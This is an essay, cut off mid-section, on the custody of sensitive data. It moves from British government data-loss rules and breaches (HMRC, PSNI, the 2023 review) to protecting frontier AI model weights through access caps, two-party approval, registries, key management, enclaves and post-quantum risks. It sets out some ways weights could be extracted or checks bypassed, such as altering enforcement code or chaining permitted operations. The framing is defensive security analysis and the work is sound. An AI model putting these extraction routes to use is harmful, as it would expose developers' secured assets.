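The government had promised Parliament annual reports on how well departments were following the rules. The Cabinet Office published the first, *Protecting Information in Government*, in January 2010. Returns from 20 departments showed that they had implemented 99.1 per cent of the required measures. They had encrypted more than 100,000 devices, named over 9,000 data owners and trained more than 450,000 civil servants. In a pilot survey of 11 public bodies, 93 per cent of staff said they were aware of data security policies and followed them.

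These are impressive numbers for 18 months' work, and the encryption figure probably matters most. Proper encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop whether or not its owner took the training seriously. But the report gives no total to compare the 100,000 encrypted devices with, so readers can't tell how many laptops and sticks were still unencrypted.

The 99.1 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. Departments assessed themselves, and the report's annex describes several measures, including naming an owner for every collection of data, as "building", meaning that work on them was still under way. The 9,000 owners were existing managers who had taken on an extra duty, and the total does not show how many had ever refused a request.

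The report contains no figures on whether departments were losing less data. A count of losses would have been hard to interpret because the new rules also made staff report losses and near misses more reliably, so reported losses could have risen while actual losses fell. The Cabinet Office also did not publish the share of lost devices that were encrypted, which would have been a fairer test because it depends less on how many losses staff report.

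HMRC's new Managed Data Transfer Service was closer to what Poynter had wanted. From October 2008 it logged and controlled movements of data, and staff had to show evidence of approval for each one. It handled large electronic transfers as well as CDs, memory sticks and floppy discs. HMRC was therefore still making physical transfers in 2010, but through a single system. This is probably the most useful part of the progress report for someone designing custody rules, because the same system that moved the data also required approval and logged the transfer.

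### The 2023 review

In the summer of 2023, a series of accidental public sector data breaches led the Cabinet Office to look at the problem again. It finished its report that November and kept it private for almost two years. The Independent reported that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, pressed for its release. In a covering letter, *Library deposit of Information Security Review* (McFadden, 2025), the minister asked for the report to go into Parliament's library on 28 August 2025.

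A small team had three weeks to produce the Cabinet Office's *Information Security Review 2023 Final Report* (2025). They worked mostly from documents and did not have time to consult all the organisations involved, so they filled some gaps with assumptions based on their own experience. They had not fully tested their recommendations or worked out what resources these would need. They also set aside a ransomware attack on a supplier of police identity cards to concentrate on accidents.

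They found three recurring problems. Staff exported sensitive data from databases into spreadsheets, where the databases' controls no longer applied. Staff also sent emails to the wrong people, or showed every recipient's address to all the others. And they published spreadsheets without noticing personal data in hidden rows, columns or tabs.

In the worst case, in August 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom of information request with a spreadsheet that had begun as a routine download from its personnel database. A hidden extra worksheet contained the surnames, initials, ranks and locations of about 10,000 officers and staff. The spreadsheet was online for up to three hours, and the chief constable later said he was confident that dissident republicans had obtained the data. A senior officer estimated the cost of the breach at £174 million to £217 million.

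In 2021 the Ministry of Defence sent an email to 245 Afghans who had worked with British forces, with every recipient's address visible to the others. Poynter had encouraged HMRC to replace post with email partly because an email was less likely than a letter to go to the wrong address. That may be true of each message, but one email can expose hundreds of people at once without anyone carrying anything out of the building.

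The review does not show that the 2008 rules solved the problem of lost media, even though its only detailed example is the HMRC loss, which it misdates to 2008. The reviewers chose high-profile accidents, and the loss of an encrypted laptop seldom becomes one, so their list would omit most losses in which encryption protected the data. Losses might also have fallen without any rules, because by 2023 staff could send large files over networks and had less need for discs and sticks.

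The list may also understate the losses that still happened. The reviewers mention three breaches at the Northern Irish police that August but concentrate on one. The police said at the time that another involved a laptop and documents stolen from a car.

The review is better evidence that rules about media leave people other ways to move data. An official who could not copy 10,000 records to a memory stick without approval could still export them to a spreadsheet and attach it to an email. The aggregation rule covers any source of information on 1,000 people, so in principle it applied to such a spreadsheet, but the reviewers found too few controls on these exports. In their checklist for senior officials, they tell database owners to ask why someone wants the data and to offer an anonymised version if that would be enough.

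The encryption rule has lasted better than the data owner role. The Ministry of Justice's *Removable media* guidance still requires staff to encrypt any portable storage they use for work and describes this as a mandatory government measure. Software can apply encryption automatically, whereas a data owner has to stay attentive. The 2023 team found that the guidance for data owners dated from 2013, with a minor update in 2018, and had become inconsistent with other policies. They recommended reviewing the role by September 2024 and left open whether the government should keep it.

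Officials told Onwurah in August 2025 that the government had implemented 12 of the 14 recommendations, according to Civil Service World's *Government warned of need to go 'further and faster'*. The Information Commissioner wanted the rest done "as a matter of urgency".

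## Permission to copy weights and the record of copies

HMRC staff had to fill in a form to get a scan from the mainframe, but could then copy it without asking anyone. A developer of a secret model has to control both steps by deciding who may copy the weights and on whose authority, and then keeping track of the copies. RAND's 2024 report gives detailed advice on all of this.

### Fewer copies, and fewer people who can reach them

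RAND advises developers to keep their weights in a few centrally managed places, because most other protections only work on copies the security team knows about. Weights are easier to centralize than most secrets. In its later report on training methods, RAND noted that a developer can gather weights onto secured servers, while ideas about how to train a model spread through code, documents and conversations.

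The requirements get stricter with each security level.

| Level | Where copies may be | Who can get at them | What the developer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mainly in ordinary cloud data centres | Relevant groups of employees | Which account opened the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Only on servers with access control and encryption | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | Every sensitive action, in a log that nobody can edit |
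| SL3 | A few centrally managed locations | At most 20 people can make copies | Each authorised copy of the full weights |
| SL4 | Physically separate systems with tightly managed connections | Nobody can physically reach the weights alone or in a pair without further approval | Every physical entry, on paper and digitally |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, except for copies that serve users | Everyone works under supervision | As at SL4 |

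At SL2, researchers may still copy weights to another server, and RAND accepts that some of these copies may be "untracked". The developer must either block copies that break its rules or search the network for them regularly. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most frontier developers were at about this level. Many of them therefore probably had no complete list of their copies.

The big change comes at SL3, where employees can no longer make extra copies whenever they want. If a developer needs a full copy for a new data centre, several people have to approve that specific request, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. They approve a fixed number of copies, all of which stay inside the access control system.

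RAND also caps the number of people with other kinds of access at SL3. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out, and up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network. All staff have to renew their permissions periodically.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such caps. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts access to the low tens of people. Others thought so large a cut was unnecessary or impractical. RAND therefore chose figures it judged a reasonable compromise, and nobody has shown that the threshold for safety lies between 20 and 40 people.

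Simple arithmetic supports the case for small numbers, though. Suppose each person with access has a one in a thousand chance each year of stealing the weights or losing control of their account to a thief. That figure is invented for the example. If these events are independent, then for *n* people:

chance of at least one compromised person = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance is about 2 per cent a year for 20 people and 63 per cent for 1,000. Vetting staff more carefully lowers the risk from each person, but a developer with 1,000 people on the list would need to cut that risk to about a fiftieth to match the group of 20.

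### Two-party authorisation

Under two-party authorisation, nobody can carry out a sensitive action alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied this to its weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An employee who needed access went through four steps:

1. The employee proved their identity with a physical security key, a small device that a thief cannot copy by stealing a password.
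2. They gave a reason for needing the weights.
3. A second person authorised the request at the time the employee made it.
4. The employee got access for a limited period, after which it ended automatically.

At Anthropic, an employee whose request went unanswered got no access. The same rule at HMRC would have stopped the March 2007 transfer, at least until someone made a decision. Anthropic's employees also lost their access after a set time unless they asked for it again, which improves on the yearly sample checks in the British rules of 2008.

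The second approval helps most when few people have access, because a large group is likely to include two compromised people eventually. If a thief needs two compromised people, the yearly risk in the example falls from 2 per cent to about 0.02 per cent for the group of 20, but only from 63 to 26 per cent for the group of 1,000.

Real risks are less independent than this. Two colleagues can fall for the same phishing email, and an honest colleague may approve a dishonest request because the reason sounds plausible. Anthropic did not specify whether the second person had to come from another team. If teammates approve each other's requests many times a week, they may stop reading the reasons.

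The security standard Anthropic was trying to meet covered ordinary employees but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, a category that included anyone who had standing access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access to them. The standard therefore did not cover dishonesty by the people who used the two-party system. The system may still have deterred them, but Anthropic's stated reason for it was that a thief who took over one account would be less likely to reach the weights.

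An engineer could also get around the check by changing the software that enforces it. RAND's SL3 therefore requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code and allows no emergency command that lets one person skip the review. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight. Anthropic listed "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the problems it was still working to reduce.

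Permission to use the weights should also be separate from permission to copy them. Anthropic described approval for access, and an employee who can access a plain file can usually copy it. RAND's caps separate the two permissions, allowing only a fifth as many people to copy the weights as to run their own code on them.

Anthropic built these controls to satisfy version 2.2 of its safety policy. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. The 2025 account is therefore good evidence of how one leading developer set up the system, but not of exactly how it works today.

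### Copies at partner companies

A developer's approval system does not control what happens in another company's data centre. In October 2023, OpenAI said that it distributed the weights of its unreleased models only to Microsoft, and that other outsiders used its most capable models through its servers. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes the statement, which may not match OpenAI's current arrangements.

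Under RAND's SL3, a developer may store weights with a cloud provider on machines that no other customer shares, but no third-party service may have access to the weights. This rule is hard to reconcile with a business in which partners serve the model to their own customers. Anthropic responded to this problem in 2025 by requiring partners to use controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs, review of their code by more than one person, and approval before anyone deploys a model.

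Contract terms did not stop PA Consulting's employee from making an unapproved copy. A partner's promise not to copy weights without permission is much more reliable if its machines block unapproved copies and the developer can inspect the logs.

### What the EU code and California's law ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest thing to a public custody rule for weights. It was published on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers the most advanced models.

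Developers that sign the code agree to keep a "secure internal registry of all devices and locations" where they store unreleased weights. They also agree to set up alerts in case someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage, and to check at least every six months which people and programs have permission to access the weights. The code also asks for a policy on removable media, so it carries over the older rules about discs and memory sticks.

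Under the code, signatories are to ensure that weights are "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate", with at least 256-bit security and the keys in a dedicated security chip. The wording is unclear, because a company could argue that "as appropriate" lets it leave some stored copies unencrypted despite the word "always". When a computer decrypts the weights for use, it should put them only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

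The registry is meant to account for all copies, but the code only calls for a list of the places that hold them. A company could correctly list a storage system in Virginia without knowing how many copies it contained, who had made them or why. Full custody would also require recording a name for each copy, or at least for each group of copies.

Elsewhere in the code, companies are to make suitable executives, such as the heads of research or product, responsible for managing the most serious risks. These executives pass narrower duties to operational managers, and another executive, who must not also run research or products, monitors the work. This is an improvement on the British data owner of 2008, who was usually a manager in the business that wanted to use the data. But managing risks is a broader job than deciding on requests for copies, so a company still has to name the person who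 can refuse a request.

Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim if they justify the change to the EU's AI Office. The security commitments end once a company publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them. They also do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the law's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission starts enforcing them a year later. Developers that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply.

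California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, is much less specific. Large developers must publish a document explaining, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law does not require a register or a second approval. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report, if it leads to death or injury. A developer that lost a copy but saw no resulting harm might therefore have nothing to report under that definition.

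### Access in place of the file

The auditors at HMRC wanted a sample of the database and received all of it. A sample of a model's weights would be no use to most people, because the model cannot run on one weight in every hundred. A developer can instead keep the weights and send people the results of using the model.

Ordinary customers already use models without holding a copy of the weights when they send questions to the developer's servers. NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, discusses a broader version called structured access, in which someone decides who may perform each kind of task. One group might only be allowed to ask the model questions, while another could also fine-tune it or build it into a product.

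The developer's own researchers need to do more than ask the model questions. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two functions that run alongside the weights. The first takes text the researcher has converted to numbers and returns the output of the model's last layer. The second takes a signal describing how that output should change and calculates the corresponding change in the input. Trusted researchers can use these functions in training experiments without reading the weights.

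The security team has to check such functions carefully. Even a function that returns only a single weight of the researcher's choice could expose the whole model, because a program could call it a trillion times. RAND warns that an engineer could also extract the weights through a function that scores the model by any formula the engineer supplies.

Some work needs direct access to the weights, and for this RAND suggests an isolated computer in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. The fraud unit's computer at HMRC nearly fit this description. If the auditors had travelled to Washington to draw their sample on it, the full database could have stayed there.

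Such rooms are expensive, and it is hard to provide enough of them for a large research staff. RAND also notes that many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights. A developer that blocks this access will therefore make work hardest for the researchers who use these tools, some of whom are trying to find out whether the model is safe.

Outside evaluators are in a similar position to the auditors. The EU code calls for developers to give them suitable access to the model, which can include the intermediate numbers it computes and versions with fewer safety measures. Developers can provide much of this through an interface, so an evaluator may not need a copy of the weights. The code also calls for developers to consider the security risks of deeper access, a discussion HMRC and the NAO never had.

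An auditor with 1,000 benefit records cannot work out the other 25 million, but someone with controlled access to a model can train another model to imitate it by collecting enough of its answers. RAND therefore wants developers to watch for users who seem to be doing this and block them. The imitation may be worse than the original, and training it takes computing power that a thief with the weight file would not need.

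### Copies that nobody asked for

A named owner and a written record work for weights much as they do for discs if a person asks for each copy, but software makes most copies of weights without anyone asking.

Storage systems make some of the copies of model weights. A large system typically keeps several copies of every file on different machines, or splits the file into pieces and adds extra ones so it can rebuild those that are lost. When a disk fails, the system automatically replaces the lost data, sometimes in another building, while the engineer who saved the weights still sees one file.

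Inference servers make many more copies of the weights. When more users arrive, scheduling software starts a server on another group of chips, and that server fetches the weights from central storage. It often saves them in a cache on its own disk before loading them into memory, so that it can restart quickly. When demand falls, the software shuts the server down, but the cache may stay on the disk until something else needs the space.

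Training software saves checkpoints on a schedule, and a separate program may copy them to long-term storage. When a computer crashes, it may also write the contents of its memory to a file on disk so that engineers can find the fault. If the computer was running a model, that file can contain some or all of the weights.

An approval system designed for people cannot keep up with this rate of copying. The example fleet of 10,000 chips, in groups of eight, holds 1,250 copies in memory, one per group. If each group reloads the weights once a week, the fleet makes 65,000 new copies a year, or nearly 180 a day, not counting caches. Two people who had to approve each copy would soon do so without checking.

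A log of approvals would therefore show a handful of copies while thousands existed. Automatic logs can fill part of the gap, because the serving software can write an entry every time it loads the weights, without relying on anyone to remember. But that software cannot detect when the storage system underneath it replaces a failed disk, or when a crash leaves weights in a diagnostic file. The entries also record events, so to find out which copies exist today, the security team has to match every creation with a deletion. A cache that nobody cleared looks the same in the log as one still in use.

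The number of copies depends on what the developer counts as a copy. When eight chips serve a model together, each holds only part of it, and a storage system may spread the weights across dozens of disks, none of which contains the whole model. A register with one line per copy therefore suits model weights much less well than it suited HMRC's Sets A to D.

People can still approve the arrangement under which the software makes copies. RAND's SL3 allows for this, because the approvers authorise a fixed number of copies in advance. They might let one data centre hold up to 1,300 copies, name a manager responsible for all of them, and have the system raise an alarm if the number of copies exceeds the limit. The software could then create and delete copies within that limit without further approval. Such an approval needs an end date, or it could last for years, like the standing approvals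 that the 2008 rules seem to have allowed.

For model weights, the EU's registry of places works better than a list of individual copies would, because data centres change much less often than their contents. The developer can search the disks at each listed site, and at sites that should hold no weights, and compare the results with the registry. British departments had to do much the same with their backup tapes.

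RAND also suggests leaving a fake weight file on a poorly protected server that no employee has reason to use, so that anyone who opens it sets off an alarm. Many experts doubt that this works, and although it would catch an intruder looking for stray copies, it wouldn't help the developer find those copies. For caches that the searches miss, the developer's best protection is to have encrypted them from the start, because cryptographic erasure works even on copies that nobody can find.

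## Encrypted backups and the custody of keys

A company that loses a properly encrypted backup tape should still investigate, but it need not assume that a stranger can now run its model. This holds only while the finder cannot guess the key, obtain it or break the encryption.

### How hard the HMRC password was to guess

The number of possible passwords like HMRC's, with seven letters and digits, follows from a short formula:

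possible passwords = (characters available)^(length)

Seven characters chosen from 26 letters and 10 digits allow 36⁷ combinations, or about 78 billion. If capital and small letters count as different characters, the number rises to 62⁷, or about 3.5 trillion. The times below assume a computer that tests a billion guesses a second.

| Secret | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Seven letters and digits, ignoring case | 78 billion | 78 seconds |
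| Seven letters and digits, if case counts | 3.5 trillion | 59 minutes |
| Random 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |
| Random 256-bit key | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10⁶⁰ years |

The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, so buying more computers won't help anyone guess a random key of either length. The assumed speed hardly matters for the HMRC password, because a computer a thousand times slower would need 22 hours or 41 days, and a thief who wanted the bank details of millions of families could wait that long. Both times are for seven characters picked at random, but people tend to choose words and dates, which attackers try first. Poynter also rated WinZip 8.1's encryption itself as low-grade, so guessing the password may not have been the fastest way to decrypt the data.

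Better encryption software does not make up for a short password. Many programs calculate a 256-bit key from whatever password the user types, so an attacker can guess passwords instead of keys. The software can slow down each guess, but a random password would need 43 letters and digits to be as hard to guess as a 256-bit key. Few people would willingly type that, so organisations let machines generate and store the keys. They then have to protect the place where the keys are stored.

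### File keys and master keys

Organisations with many backups often use two layers of keys:

1. The backup software generates a random key for one file and encrypts the file with it.
2. It passes this file key to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds a master key and never lets it out.
3. The module encrypts the file key with the master key and returns the result, known as a wrapped key.
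4. The software stores the wrapped key and deletes the unwrapped one.

To restore a backup, someone sends the module a request to unwrap the backup's file key. The module can withhold the key until the right people have approved the request, and it can log every release. The machine restoring the backup receives only the key to that file.

Keys are so small that a developer can use a separate one for every file. Kimi K3's 96 parts could each have their own key, and together the keys would take up 3 kilobytes. A thief who obtained one key could open only one part. Replacing the master key is also quick, because the module only has to wrap the file keys again. For a thousand 2 TB backups with one key each, it would wrap 32 kilobytes of keys and leave the 2,000 TB of encrypted data unchanged.

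However, the module will unwrap keys for anyone who authenticates as an authorised user. An intruder who can do that doesn't need the master key, so a developer has to restrict use of the module as strictly as physical access to it.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, apply two-party authorisation to keys as well as to weights. Their document is a preliminary draft of what RAND's highest security level would require, written as additions to NIST's catalogue of controls. Besides software that collects approvals, they suggest enforcing the rule by splitting the knowledge of a key between people. In the simplest version, the custodian generates a random number A, as long as the key K, and calculates a second number B:

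B = K ⊕ A

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Applying it to A and B gives back K, but either number alone gives no information about K. An engineer who could get around an approval system by changing its software cannot get the key that way, because one of the two numbers is missing. This protection ends when the two people combine their numbers, because the machine they use then holds the whole key.

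### Destroying keys, and losing them

In cryptographic erasure, the custodian destroys the key to an encrypted backup, which makes every copy unreadable at once, including tapes in a distant vault and drives that went missing years ago. If a master key encrypts the keys to individual files, destroying it makes all of those files unreadable, as long as nobody has kept the file keys in unencrypted form.

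A developer can use this to decide how long its backups last. Suppose it saves a 14 TB checkpoint every week during a three-month training run. The 13 checkpoints take up 182 TB, and their keys total 416 bytes. If the developer uses a new master key each month and destroys it a year later, that month's checkpoints all become unreadable without anyone collecting the tapes. That would deal with the leftover checkpoints that RAND worries about, including forgotten ones. A single master key for all backups would be simpler to manage, but the developer couldn't destroy it without losing the backups it still wanted.

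The weak point is the backup of the key store. If a company keeps these backups for five years, a key it destroyed last month is still in the older ones, and anyone who can restore one of them can read the tapes again. Backups of keys therefore need to expire no later than the data the keys protect. Destroying a key also does not erase plaintext that someone made while restoring a file, or a file key that an intruder copied after the module released it.

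Losing a key by accident has the same effect as destroying it on purpose, which is why the British rules of 2008 let departments leave full backup tapes unencrypted. How much a lost key matters depends on what other copies exist. If HMRC had forgotten the password to its discs, it could have ordered another scan from the mainframe. A developer that lost the keys to its backups of a model in use could copy the weights from an inference server. But a checkpoint from an unfinished training run may exist nowhere else, and losing its key could waste weeks of computation on thousands of chips.

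Keeping a copy of the master key in a second module at another site makes it much less likely that a fire or a fault will destroy every copy, but it also gives a thief a second target. Splitting the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, eases this trade-off because the company can lose two shares and still read its backups, while a thief has to obtain three.

Tamper protection has a similar drawback. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that AI chips might respond to tampering by wiping the sensitive data they hold. This would do little harm to a chip that serves a model, because it can load the weights again. But if a module holding the only copy of a master key did the same, a saboteur could make a developer's backups permanently unreadable by prising the module open.

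### Keys as things to carry and guard

A 2 TB weight file is more than 60 billion times larger than its key. The key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, the usual notation. An employee could photograph it, write it down or read it over the phone, and a network monitor that flags large transfers would not flag an email containing it.

A thief needs both the encrypted file and its key, but the file may be easier to get. A company encrypts its backups partly so that it can store them with outside firms and send them by courier. If a tape goes missing on the way and a thief has it, the thief needs only the key to read it.

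HMRC's handling of passwords shows how key custody can fail. The auditor recalled that in March 2007 the junior IT officer handed him the two discs together with a piece of paper that had the passwords on it. If he had left both on a train in the same bag, whoever found it could have opened the discs. In October the officials sent the password separately, but by email, and Poynter's account implies that by 25 October the password for Set D was in at least three people's mailboxes.

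The old custody rules suit master keys better than weights. A developer may have thousands of copies of its weights, most of them made by software, but it needs only a few master keys. People create these keys deliberately, the keys last for months or years, and their number doesn't grow with the number of users. It is therefore practical to keep a register with one line for each copy of a key.

| Rule for discs | Equivalent for keys |
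|---|---|
| Copy only the data the job needs | Release the key to one file and keep the master key in its module |
| Get the data owner's written approval | Have two people approve each release to a person |
| Record who holds each disc | Record every module and every share of a split key, with its holder |
| Send discs by tracked courier | Send the key by a different route, after the drive has arrived |
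| Destroy discs and certify it | Destroy every module, share and backup that contains the key |

Like model weights, and unlike a disc, a key can be stolen without going missing. Hardware security modules largely solve this problem for master keys because the key cannot leave the module. An inspector can count the modules and notice a missing one as easily as a missing disc. File keys lose this protection once a module releases them to an ordinary server.

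### Why encryption stops when the model runs

Encryption protects a backup well because the backup is not in use. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but it is not yet practical at the speed and scale that large models need, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. A server therefore still has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model.

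Confidential computing is an attempt to decrypt data in as small a place as possible. It uses processors that can set up a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which the rest of the machine cannot read. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how these processors encrypt data before putting it in memory and decrypt it only when a calculation needs it. This is supposed to protect the data even if an intruder has taken over the operating system. The hardware also turns off debugging tools inside the enclave, since an engineer could otherwise use them to read its contents.

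An enclave can also prove which software it is running, a process called attestation. This allows a developer to make the release of a key conditional:

1. The developer uploads encrypted weights and leaves the key with a key management service.
2. As the server starts, its security hardware takes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software it loads.
3. The hardware signs the list of fingerprints.
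4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list the developer has approved.
5. If they match, the service lets the enclave, and nothing outside it, use the key to decrypt the weights.

Here people only have to approve the software and the conditions, and the key service applies those conditions at each reload of the weights. People could not approve every reload in a large fleet.

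Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell products of this kind, called Nitro Enclaves, Confidential Space and Confidential VMs. These are the vendors' own proposals for protecting a customer's data on machines the vendors run, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say they provide only some of the guarantees a developer needs. The developer has to trust that nobody has stolen the secret key the hardware uses to sign its fingerprints, because a thief could use it to make any server look approved. The developer also has to trust that the vendor's staff cannot get in, which is hard for outsiders to check, although a third party has reviewed Amazon's system. Some of the custody problem has therefore moved to another company, which has to guard small secrets of its own.

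According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND wants the key to the weights generated and stored inside the enclave for models that need SL4 or SL5 protection. This suits a copy that serves users, because no employee handles the key. It would be a poor way to protect a backup, since the key could be lost with the machine that holds it. The developer therefore needs a separate key for its backups, kept outside the enclave. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers only models in use, and they warn that insecure backups could defeat it.

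### What current chips lack

Large models run mainly on AI accelerators, specialised chips separate from a server's main processor, so the protection has to cover both. In the simplest design, only the accelerator can use the key, and the main processor passes along encrypted weights that it cannot read. In another, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so an attacker could look for unencrypted weights on either chip.

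Thiergart and colleagues found in March 2026 that commercial accelerators still fell short of what SL5 would require. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300, rely on an enclave in the main processor for memory isolation and software checks. The accelerator cannot shut out the rest of the machine by itself, so a flaw in that enclave could expose the weights on both the processor and the accelerator.

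Vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to withstand. For custody this may be the most serious gap, because a data centre technician, or a thief who has taken a whole server, can work on the hardware directly. RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 include protection against such attacks. Until chips provide that protection, developers need locked rooms and people they can trust, much as HMRC's fraud unit did.

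An intruder could still combine approved operations that are harmless separately. One operation might select part of a table of numbers, and another might send results to the user. An intruder who controls the order in which they run could send out the weights piece by piece. Checking that each operation has a valid signature does not prevent this.

Thiergart and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the main processor out of the trusted part of the system and has the accelerator's built-in software verify the order of tasks. Alternatively, a developer could combine many operations into larger programs and allow only the programs it has verified cannot leak data. This does not depend on the chip makers, but it creates more work for the developer's engineers. New hardware features take years to build, and the draft leaves open whether suitable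 accelerators will arrive in time for its target of 2028 or 2029.

### How long a lost backup has to stay unreadable

A company can re-encrypt the tapes it still has, but not one it has lost. Whoever finds a lost tape can keep it until someone discovers a better attack on the encryption. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

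The encryption therefore has to last as long as the contents could do harm. For the child benefit discs, that is a human lifetime, because a baby whose date of birth was on them in 2007 could still be alive in the 2090s.

Weights probably need to stay unreadable for much less time. Few thieves in 2026 would want a tape of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, when they could download Kimi K3. The EU code's security commitments similarly lapse once anyone can download a more capable model. But models can memorise parts of their training data, so if a developer has fine-tuned one on a hospital's records, a lost copy may need to stay unreadable for as long as the records themselves.

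Nobody knows when a published model will overtake a secret one, so it makes sense to choose encryption that should last for decades. Encrypting the file with a 256-bit key instead of a 128-bit key adds only 16 bytes and a little computing time. The methods that protect the key are more likely to fail than the encryption of the file.

### Public-key methods and the results of late 2026

File encryption normally uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so the sender and recipient must both already have it. Public-key methods avoid this with a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. NIST explains that public-key methods need too much processing to encrypt more than very small amounts of data, but are practical for establishing keys. A developer sending a backup to a partner might therefore encrypt the weights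 with an ordinary 256-bit key, then encrypt that key with the partner's public key.

An attacker who breaks the public-key method gets the 32-byte key and can open the file, however strong the file's own encryption is.

Future quantum computers are expected to threaten file encryption much less than widely used methods of establishing keys, such as RSA and Diffie-Hellman (Regenscheid, 2026, slides for NIST). The best general quantum method for searching through keys would reduce the work of guessing a 256-bit key to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would still take about 10²² years at a billion steps a second.

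*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for the transition, which focuses on key establishment and digital signatures. The main replacement for establishing keys is ML-KEM, whose security depends on certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice problems of this type. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack has an advantage only on lattices far larger than those in the standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers calculated that using it against ML-KEM would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible.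 They expect others to improve the attack. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its new standards. It also told organisations to adopt them faster.

A separate set of discoveries is more worrying for backups that already exist. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed findings that affect some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the affected methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026) collected what outside experts had inferred or heard. They suspected the older public-key methods, especially elliptic curves, a common alternative to RSA. Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one widely used curve, P-256, was broken. None of this suggests a weakness in the encryption on the files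 themselves, though the agencies have not ruled one out.

A developer can avoid public-key methods for most of its backups. When a backup is for the developer's own use, a module can wrap the file key with a symmetric master key. Storing the wrapped key in a central key store is also safer than storing it on the tape. Someone who obtains a lost tape can then attack only the file encryption, and the developer can rewrap the key if the old method starts to look weak. But the tape becomes useless if the key store is lost, so the store needs its own backups.

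If a partner must receive the key over a network, the developer can combine two public-key methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. CIRG encourages such hybrids, and also recommends the highest security level that an application can support and systems that let engineers replace a method quickly. Quick replacement protects future transfers, but not a tape held by someone who recorded the earlier exchange of its key.

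If someone broke the digital signature method a server uses for its software fingerprints, they could forge attestations from then on and obtain keys. But they could not use old signatures to decrypt old tapes, so a developer that replaced the method before anyone broke it would be safe from this attack.

Changing keys too quickly is also risky. Writing the day before the agencies' announcement, Ryan thought that users of the new standards were more likely to expose data by making a mistake in a rushed key change than by keeping their existing keys. With backups, a mistake can also make the data unreadable to its owner, who may not find out until the backup is needed. A developer should restore some files with the new wrapped keys before deleting the old ones.

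## Staff devices and the leaks on record

Even if a developer keeps its weights encrypted in a few guarded data centres, their security depends on employees' laptops, because staff use the laptops to access the weights.

### How weights and logins reach a laptop

Researchers put weights on their own machines mainly for convenience. Someone debugging the code that loads a weight file can work faster with a local copy than by waiting for the company's servers. No ordinary laptop can run a trillion-parameter model at a useful speed, but many can store one, because a 4-bit copy takes up half a terabyte and their drives hold 1 or 2 TB.

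The best public evidence that developers still allowed this in 2025 is Thiergart's remark that weights were sometimes on researchers' laptops. The evidence is thin, because the remark was a single sentence in a talk and she gave no figure for how many companies or machines it covered. She was well placed to know, since she co-led a task force of about 40 people from across the industry working towards SL5. She also thought some frontier developers were far behind the others on security. But her remark is a year and a half old and the industry changes quickly, so it may no longer describe any leading developer.

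It is harder to keep logins off laptops than to keep weight files off them. When an employee logs in to a server, the laptop usually stores a session token, which is data proving that the user has already logged in. Without it, the employee would have to log in again for every action. An attacker who uses malware to copy the token can often act as that employee from another computer until the token expires. Like an encryption key, a token is tiny compared with the weights it gives access to.

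Anthropic listed employees' devices first among the six routes of attack it considered in 2025. Its examples were infected files, phishing for passwords and physical theft. It also considered that intruders might break into an office to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, or coerce an employee into helping. In most of these cases, an attacker who has compromised a laptop still has to gain wider access to the company's systems, find the weights and get them out.

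### Controls on the device

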